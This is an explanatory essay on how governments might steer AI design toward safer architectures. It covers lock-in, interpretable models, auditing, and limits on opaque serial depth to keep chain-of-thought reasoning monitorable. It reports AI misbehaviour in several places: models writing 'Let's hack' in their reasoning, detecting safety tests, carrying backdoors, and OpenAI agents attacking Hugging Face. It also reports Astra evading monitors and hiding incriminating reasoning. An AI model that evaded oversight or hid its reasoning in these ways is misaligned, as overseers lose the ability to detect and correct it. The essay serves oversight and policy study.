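# Whether regulators could steer AI development toward safer architectures

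## What would it mean for a government to steer the design of AI?

The architecture of an AI system is the structure of its computation and its connections to tools, memory and other systems. Most leading general-purpose systems have the same basic architecture, in which developers train a transformer (a type of neural network) on very large amounts of data and then link it to software through which it can act. Some researchers and campaigners believe other architectures would be safer and want governments to push developers towards them.

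A government steers the design of AI when it tries to change what developers build, so that a system does the same job with a different internal design. People debating AI regulation often confuse this with two other approaches. One is to slow AI down, for instance by limiting the computing power that any developer may use. The other is to restrict what people do with AI, for instance by forbidding banks to refuse a loan on a machine's output alone. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) drew a similar distinction, observing that policy can accelerate a technology, decelerate it or alter the course of its development.

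Proposals tend to combine steering AI development with slowing it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed an international body that would encourage safer architectures, restrict the training of today's opaque models, and stop building altogether whenever it could not prove the next system safe. But a policy can do one without the other. For example, a cap on computing power that applies equally to every design may slow the whole field and leave the transformer's lead unchanged.

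Rules about how AI is used can also fail to affect its design. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) modelled a bargain between the developer of a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular market. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both companies raise safety and performance above the unregulated level. This mathematical result concerns two stylised firms and does not compare architectures, but it gives a reason to care about rules that reach the original developer.

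### How today's systems work

A neural network is a calculation done in stages called layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how strongly one part of the calculation affects another. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Critics call such models black boxes because no programmer writes the rules that the network ends up following.

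To run a transformer, software first cuts the text into short pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. In each of the model's layers, a mechanism called attention adjusts the numbers for each piece based on the other pieces that affect its meaning. In "the trophy would not fit in the case because it was too big", attention can add information from "trophy" to the numbers for "it". The layer then processes the numbers for each piece separately. After the final layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so a long answer takes thousands of runs.

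Each run of the model goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step work it can do in that run. Writing down intermediate steps lets the model do more, because its earlier text becomes input to later runs. Developers now train models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and confidently justified it. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. People can read a chain of thought, although it may not reflect everything that led to the answer. Some experimental designs leave less to read because they use recurrent depth, which passes the model's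 internal state through the same layers several times before the model writes the next piece of text.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions. Developers build one by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives a model access to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer's controls. The model writes a command, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. The same model can therefore power a chatbot or an agent that buys things online. "Design" includes both the model and its scaffolding, and a regulator could set rules for either.

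### Why developers settled on this design

Performance is the obvious reason for the transformer's lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits the transformer with significant improvements in translation, language processing, image recognition and speech recognition. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an alternative called linear models, which compress all the text they have processed into a fixed-size memory. They need less computation, but a fixed memory loses detail, and transformers can copy far longer passages. Hybrids of the two have reached comparable performance at high efficiency. Performance therefore accounts for much of the transformer's lead, though perhaps not all of it.

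Hardware accounts for some of the rest. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the chips and software of its day, whether or not it is the best idea. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time were poor at multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for games and animation, turned out to be very good at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to classify cats. A year later, Hooker notes, another paper reported doing the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

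The transformer suits those chips unusually well because its computation consists mostly of large, regular multiplications. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), that fit attracted better tools, more benchmarks and more investment, which made the design still more attractive. The paper adds that none of this proves any rival design is better. Hooker gives the capsule network as an example of a design that this process disadvantaged. Its inventors intended it to handle rotated objects in images better, but it ran reasonably well on ordinary processors and badly on GPUs. Its supporters could hardly commission a more suitable chip, since by Hooker's estimate a new one typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

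Programmers' skills also favour the established design. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but were clumsy for neural networks. Today's software libraries and engineers' experience favour transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chipmakers may increase this advantage by specialising their products for transformers, which would entrench a design that was merely expedient.

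### Increasing returns and lock-in

A technology has increasing returns to adoption when each new user makes it more valuable to the next. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once one side happens to gain enough of a lead, everyone joins it. That side may not be the better one, and a small reward to individual drivers will not get them to switch. This is an example of lock-in, in which an early lead makes a design too hard to replace even if a rival is better.

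Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates the mechanism with a numerical example from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, two designs compete, and the payoff from each depends only on how many people have already adopted it.

| Previous adopters of that design | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from design A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
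| Payoff from design B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A. That raises A's payoff and leaves B's at 4, so the next adopter chooses A too, and so does everyone after. After ninety adoptions, A's payoff is 19. B's would have been 31 if all ninety had chosen it instead.

With the same figures, a government that prefers B pays more if it delays. If it acts at the outset, it must pay the first adopter about 6 to switch. The subsidy shrinks as B gains users and reaches zero after twenty, for a total of about 63. If the government waits until ninety people have adopted A, it must start at 15 and subsidize fifty adopters, for a total of about 380. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in.

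Some economists don't accept that markets get stuck like this. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate choices that look wrong only in hindsight from mistakes that people could have recognised and avoided at the time. They think avoidable mistakes are rare. If buyers can see that B will be better, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. Puffert replies that people seldom have such foresight about a new technology.

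For AI, the objection raises reasons both for and against government action. The owner of B can recover early losses only if customers will pay for whatever makes B better. If B's advantage is a lower risk of harm to people who are not customers, the owner may have nothing to charge for, and A can win even when everyone correctly foresees how the two designs will develop. That favors government action, but if nobody can yet tell which design is safer, officials cannot either, and an early subsidy could entrench the wrong one.

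### The candidate designs and the levers

Advocates of safer architectures mostly mean one of three families. Inherently interpretable models are built so that people can follow how they reach an output, without a separate explanation added afterwards. Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions and has no goals of its own. The third family relies on formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification, for example that a controller never opens two particular valves at once.

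A government has four main levers for moving developers towards any of them:

- **Mandates** are legal requirements about how developers build their systems or what those systems must achieve, with penalties for disobedience.
- **Purchasing** uses the government's weight as a customer. It buys only systems that meet its conditions, in the hope that suppliers will then sell the same systems to everyone else.
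- **Research funding** pays for work on designs that private investors neglect, as American naval money did for the light-water reactor.
- **Liability** makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause. It leaves the choice of design to them and makes a dangerous choice more expensive.

Governments can support chosen projects with money or, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, with time on public supercomputers. The sums may have to be large. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of safety research. Deep understanding of how models reason was among the areas rated highly important but unlikely to advance much with $10 million over two years. Each area received only about five assessments on average, so the finding is a rough guide.

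Mandates come in different forms. A design mandate fixes the technical design. For example, a building code might require every stairwell door to be steel. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the design open, so the code might instead require the door to hold back a fire for thirty minutes. Technology forcing sets a requirement that existing technology cannot meet, so that firms must develop something new. For example, a city might announce that in five years it will license only buses quieter than any now on sale. The classic case is the exhaust limits that brought the catalytic converter into American cars.

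### What has to be true for steering to work

Whichever lever a government pulls, four conditions have to hold.

To steer AI design toward safety, a government needs someone who can identify the safer design. This is hard because a design may be safer in one respect and worse in another, and its advocates may have tested it only on small systems. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* called for governments to act on the distinction between safer and less safe designs, but acknowledged that substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures was lacking.

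To steer AI design, a government needs a rule that defines which designs it covers. "Transformer" is hard to define precisely because a developer can build a hybrid in which only a few of the layers are transformer layers. "Interpretable" is even vaguer, since a model that its own engineers can follow may be unclear to an inspector. A performance standard avoids naming a design, but then the regulator needs a trustworthy test of safety.

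*The capability penalty is bearable.* The capability penalty is the lost performance or extra cost of choosing the safer design; the MAGIC proposal calls it a "safety tax". How much is bearable depends on the buyer. A hospital might accept a slower system that it can check, but a software company whose rivals use the faster one probably would not.

*The rule must be hard for developers to escape.* They might move abroad, relabel a product, or comply in a way that changes very little. A company could sell a model that only answers questions, and a customer could turn it into an agent within hours by adding some scaffolding. To prevent this, the government would have to regulate customers too, or define its terms so broadly that the rule covers a lot of harmless software.

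## Can AI be built so that people understand how it works?

Some AI models are simple enough for a person to work through by hand. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, with an answer at the end of each branch. In a scorecard, facts such as someone's age and number of past arrests add points to a total, which corresponds to a level of risk. Both are inherently interpretable because a person can read the exact steps the computer carries out.

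Alternatively, a developer can train an opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. The explanation is often a simpler model that imitates the opaque model's answers. For images, it may be a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Neither kind of explanation reproduces the opaque model's own calculation.

### The case against explaining black boxes

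The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks courts and hospitals should not rely on such explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she pointed out that no explanation can match the original model everywhere, since one that did would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which. Some explanations also carry very little information. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose saliency map is essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

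An explanation of a model can also match the model's outputs but be wrong about how it produces them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race was a factor in their model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the journalists' model could have fitted the scores even if COMPAS did not use race itself.

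Her alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. An algorithm found them by minimising

share of wrong answers + λ × number of rules

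where λ is the error that the designer will accept to get rid of one rule. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin denied that making a model interpretable usually makes it much less accurate. She noted that a well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, was not based on data. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Understanding the models let the team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. She suggested forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also made a weaker proposal, to require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate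 interpretable methods are on the same task.

Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as "age" or "prior arrests". A language model receives text, which has no such columns. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that deep learning replaces features people choose in advance with billions of opaque ones that the model learns in training. Rudin accepted that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thought developers could build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Her proposed ban would not affect language models until somebody built an interpretable one that performed equally well.

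### Credit refusals

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to follow a rule that favours interpretable models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, telling an applicant that they did not reach the lender's qualifying score is not enough. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored.

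A scorecard makes it easy to identify the main reason for refusing a loan. Suppose a lender requires 100 points, and an applicant gets 35 for time in their job, 20 for payment history and 30 for low existing debt, for a total of 85. One method the official commentary on the regulation accepts is to compare each figure with the average for applicants who only just passed. If those averages are 28, 42 and 32, the applicant is 7 points above average on employment, 22 below on payment history and 2 below on debt. Payment history is therefore the main reason for the refusal, and an inspector can check this by repeating the calculation.

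The regulation makes some designs risky to use, though it does not name any. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. That was guidance, so withdrawing it would leave the underlying duty in place.

It is hard to say how much the law did to make scorecards popular, because scoring systems are much older. Rudin traces them to a parole model of 1928. A lender may also run a complex model and calculate reasons afterwards, a practice Rudin objects to. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn in *Interpretability as Alignment* that people can manipulate SHAP, a popular tool for calculating such reasons, so that it attributes a decision to harmless inputs and hides the influence of a sensitive one. A duty to give reasons may therefore lead to more explanation software but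 no simpler models, unless somebody checks the reasons. Rudin thought credit scoring was "possibly" a field where interpretable models could be as accurate as black boxes, but her detailed comparisons are from criminal justice and the electrical grid.

Credit suits this kind of rule because the lender makes one type of decision from a fixed list of inputs, and the applicant can contest a refusal. A general-purpose model accepts any text and may be used to write a poem or fix a program, so there is often no decision to give reasons for. It can write out reasons in a chain of thought, but nobody can check them by redoing a calculation.

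The precedent does apply to narrow uses. A government could require courts that predict rearrest to use only models whose calculations an inspector can follow and repeat. That rule would keep language models out of those decisions, but it would not change their design. To change the design, someone has to build a language model whose workings people can understand.

### Removing most of the connections

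Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, part by part, what a neural network computes. It is difficult because each neuron, one of the small units that make up a layer, connects to thousands of others and usually does several unrelated jobs. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to prevent these problems from arising.

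The team trained an ordinary transformer, but after each adjustment of the weights, the software kept the largest ones in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread a concept across many neurons.

Most of the models had eight layers and could read only 256 pieces of text at a time. The researchers trained them on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the job, by freezing as many units as possible at their average values while keeping performance at a set level. The sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in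 dense models (ordinary models, with few zero weights) that predicted text equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quote, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model uses it. The circuit still works when the rest of the network is frozen, and the model fails if the circuit is removed.

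Another circuit enabled the researchers to predict a mistake. It measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram. However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

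Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Part of this difference comes from the hardware problem that Hooker described. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Sparse models' scattered weights make poor use of the faster circuits. But the researchers argue that even a purpose-built chip could not eliminate the difference, because it would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately. A government therefore could not solve the problem just by paying for new chips.

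Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They would like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger systems. They also linked sparse models to existing dense ones, so that a change to an understandable part of the sparse model produced a matching change in the dense one. They suggest trying this on a narrow but important behaviour such as deception.

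Small circuits for chosen tasks don't explain what the rest of the network does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested nonzero weights one at a time. They set each weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing where the weight mattered. They counted the weight as interpretable only if the rule also held on new text.

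| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. Sparsity clearly helps, but the great majority of the remaining weights still have no reliable description. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

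### Building named concepts into a larger model

Guide Labs, an AI company, took a cheaper approach with Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights that it released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. The company first labelled more than a trillion pieces of text using a set of over 33,000 concepts, then inserted a concept module between an ordinary transformer and the final step that scores possible words. Each word's score is the sum of contributions from the named concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts don't capture. A user can see which concepts favoured a word and strengthen or weaken any of them.

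According to the company's own figures, Steerling-8B comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, the design reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concept module accounts for 4% of the weights, and Madsen and colleagues project that this would fall below 1% at frontier scale. No one has yet built a frontier model with this design.

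The penalty is so much lower than OpenAI's partly because less of the model can be understood. People can see which concepts contributed to a word, but the transformer that determines how strongly each concept is activated is still a dense network. A regulator that required models to be "interpretable" would have to decide whether a partly interpretable design qualifies.

It is also unclear how much control the concepts give. Guide Labs claimed in its announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that adjusting concepts could replace thousands of safety training examples. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adjusting concepts could correct medical errors. In one set of cases written by a doctor, Steerling-8B missed 85 dangerous cases and caught 47. Suppressing the concepts most associated with each type of danger corrected 17 of the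 misses but spoiled 25 of the correct answers. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, so the targeted changes did no better than random ones.

That result is a serious problem for the company's claim, though it comes from one task. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. General concepts may be a poor fit for triage.

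### What an auditor could verify

Most frontier models have no built-in concepts, so an auditor would have to study an ordinary dense network. Researchers can find a good deal of information inside one. Basu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal numbers of an open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, although the model's own answers identified only 65 of the 144 dangerous cases. But finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it. When the team tried to correct Qwen's answers by changing those internal numbers, their best attempt fixed 24% of the misses and spoiled 6% of the correct answers.

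*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) finds that interpretability has had little effect outside research, despite some practical use, such as Anthropic's examination of internal activity during a safety audit of its model Claude. Many studies look at how a small model predicts a single word. Rewording the prompt or training a model further often changes its behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods do. Most of these methods also require the model's weights, which leading developers keep private. A law could give auditors access to the weights, but this would not make the methods more effective.

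Regulators badly need better methods, because ordinary testing predicts these models' behaviour poorly. Stanovsky and colleagues compare AI tests with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers at 50 km/h, physics gives good reason to expect the same at lower speeds. No comparable theory connects a language model's test results with its later behaviour. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that passes a safety test in which every dangerous request contains the word "help". The toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word, and it could still give bomb-making instructions to a child who phrased the request differently. An auditor who could trace the toy's computation might discover this, but would also have to rule out other explanations. Sengupta and colleagues note that several valid explanations may fit the same behaviour, and they warn of "explanation theater",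 in which a persuasive story fails under scrutiny.

Proving that a dangerous mechanism is absent is harder than finding one. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. An auditor can confirm this ability by finding one responsible circuit, switching it off and watching the behaviour change, but ruling it out requires accounting for every part of the network that might produce it.

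Even the most interpretable models leave too much unexplained to rule out dangerous mechanisms. The quotation-mark circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation "remain uninterpreted". In Steerling-8B, a dangerous mechanism could be in the dense transformer or in the remainder that the concepts do not capture. Tests on chosen inputs could also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers.

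An auditor could honestly certify the weaker claim that particular methods, applied to the model's actual weights, found no sign of the mechanism on a particular set of inputs. The certificate would be stronger evidence if the auditor had first planted such a mechanism in a copy of the model and confirmed that the methods could find it. If a regulator insisted on proof that the mechanism was absent, no current frontier model would qualify, and neither would Steerling-8B or OpenAI's sparse models.

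## Could a rule keep an AI's reasoning readable?

Auditors cannot yet work out a frontier model's plans from its internal numbers, but they can read the chain of thought it writes before it answers. For oversight, developers have a monitor, usually another AI model, read this text and flag anything suspicious, so that software can block the next action or a person can take a closer look. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and its actions.

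*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues that readable reasoning is a rare opportunity for safety. It cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved. OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Readable reasoning can also help people investigate an incident afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (quoted in Kahn, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, 2026).

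### Why people can read it

A transformer has to write down intermediate steps on a long problem because text is its only way of passing results from its last layer back to its first. People can usually understand this text because developers first train models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models go on using words roughly as people do. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, though Korbak and colleagues consider this habit less dependable.

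The next stage of training also helps, because developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer and ignore the steps before it. This puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look innocent, so a plan to cheat can still show up in the chain of thought even if the model would lose its reward for including it in the answer.

Developers adopted chains of thought because they made models better at hard problems, not for safety. In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak attributed the chains' readability to luck.

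Today's models happen to reason in readable text, but that could change in several ways. With much more reward-based training, the text could drift away from ordinary English, as happened in some earlier experiments. Developers could start rewarding chains of thought for being short or inoffensive, and the text would then reveal less about how the model reached its decisions. Even if they reward only the answers, training answers to look good may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A new architecture could also let models do long calculations without writing anything. A rule about architecture would address only this last risk.

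### How recurrent depth works

Recurrent depth lets a model do more computation before it writes each piece of text. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, explains it with a model that has only four layers. Ordinarily the model's internal numbers would pass through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model would then write a word. Suppose the developer sends the output of layer 3 back to layer 2, so that the model runs that pair of layers three times. The path becomes:

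1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model now runs eight layers of computation before it writes a word, but it has the weights of only four. Researchers also call this design a looped transformer.

Suppose a problem needs 80 layers of consecutive processing. The ordinary four-layer model needs at least 20 runs and writes a piece of text after each. The looped model needs 10, so a monitor gets half as many intermediate steps to read.

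Loops appeal to developers because they can make a smaller, cheaper model perform better. They are not as good as extra layers, since repeating a layer gives the model no more room to store knowledge. Each repetition also uses computing power, so a developer who adds loops on a fixed computing budget must accept a shorter chain of thought, and at some point more loops are not worth it.

In a more radical design, which researchers call latent reasoning and journalists often call "neuralese", the model writes nothing until it has finished. After each run, software feeds the model's final internal state back in as the input to the next run. This could continue for thousands of runs without producing anything a person can read, whereas a looped model has to write a word after a limited number of passes.

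### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

A regulator who wanted to limit hidden computation would need to measure it. Counting layers is unreliable because engineers disagree about what counts as one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, proposed counting much smaller steps.

The method treats the model as a circuit, a network of simple operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The analyst marks the points where people can read what is passing through, normally the input and output text. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of consecutive operations between marked points. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the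 last pair.

The same calculation can be done efficiently or wastefully, so the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that gives the same result:

opaque serial depth = the maximum, over all readable points, of the minimum, over all circuits that compute that point, of the circuit's longest path

The circuits must be of reasonable size. Otherwise a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a very shallow model. Finding the true minimum is generally impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits. For the smallest model they examined in Google's Gemma 3 family, the limit is

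4,370 + 8 × log₂(length of the text)

or 4,490 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. For the largest model they examined, the limit is 11,662.

A group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later made the definition more precise in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

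depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(length of the text) + 17)

Width is the number of values the model keeps for each piece of text. For a model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of 131,072 pieces, the base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 14 and 17. The depth is therefore about 100 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 9,000. The table compares this model with other invented models of the same width.

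| Design | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, written reasoning | 9,000 |
| 200 layers, written reasoning | 18,000 |
| 100 layers, all run twice before each word | 18,000 |
| 100 layers, 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 9,000,000 |

The second and third models can do equally long calculations without writing anything down. A ban on loops would forbid the third but allow the second, while a limit on depth would treat both the same way.

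### Depth as a legal threshold

Depth is attractive to a regulator because an official can calculate it from a developer's plans before training begins, and because the gap in depth between today's models and those with latent reasoning is very wide. Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that. A limit of 50,000 would therefore probably permit every current model of this kind and still exclude the last design in the table.

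A precise limit would be much harder to set. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of the largest Gemma model by hand as 11,662, while their software gave 14,856 because it missed some shortcuts. Under a limit of 12,000, the model would be legal only by the hand calculation. The law would have to specify a method, and somebody would have to keep it up to date, since the software needs new formulas whenever developers use operations it does not support.

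The calculation also depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes judgement. Sheffield and colleagues offer a stricter test, under which a point counts only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, nobody has since added new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat the output as a different type of data. Without the last condition, a developer could convert hidden states into strings of ordinary words, convert them back at the next run, and claim that the model was reasoning in English.

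Even the stricter measure can miss problems. It doesn't account for ordinary later training, so a model whose reasoning has turned into gibberish keeps the same depth as before. It can also raise false alarms. Redwood Research attributes the unusually high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, to a flaw in the definition, because the model's long chains involve very little computation.

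Developers might also get around the limit through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company could build a latent-reasoning model for internal use and distil it into a shallow model for sale. Sheffield and colleagues warn that the shallow model might inherit some of the deeper one's dangers, and want companies to disclose this kind of distillation. To be effective, a limit would have to cover models that companies never release.

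### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra, citing an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

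OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, replied within hours that OpenAI still cared deeply about monitoring. He put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Kahn reports that Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

Astral Codex Ten bases the comparison with GPT-4 on the fact that developers have been adding layers for years. GPT-2 had 48 and GPT-3 had 96, and there was no outcry over monitoring. If OpenAI used a loop to get a similar increase, Astra should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary model of the same depth. That is a good argument against treating loops as uniquely dangerous, but outsiders cannot check the figure it relies on. A factor of two is also not trivial, since Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth through loops is equivalent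 to years of ordinary growth.

Several experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If OpenAI made the technique respectable, rivals might adopt it and push it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and published evidence that it was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI had seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. The same day, Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely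 in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

Three days later, Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind*, writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". *Astra is hard to monitor* treats this as cause for alarm because OpenAI was also betting mainly on such monitoring.

OpenAI has confirmed that monitorability fell, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has publicly stated a limit on Astra's depth. The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth comes from an anonymous source cited by The Information. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny the claim, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out. Kahn states the claim as fact and reports that OpenAI researchers defended the company by saying it had limited its use of loops, which comes close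 to an admission. Redwood Research says the cause of the fall in monitorability is unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

The case is a problem for proposals to limit depth. If Pachocki's figure is right, monitorability fell even though Astra was at most twice as deep as a model from 2023. A modest increase in depth may do real damage to monitorability, or something else, such as a change in training, may have caused most of the decline. Either way, a limit loose enough to allow ordinary growth in depth would probably not have stopped Astra.

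### From disclosure to treaties

The mildest policy would make companies reveal what they are building. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would cover research prototypes too, because a design is easier to abandon early. Outside evaluators would verify the reports, possibly without seeing the designs, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade off performance against monitorability.

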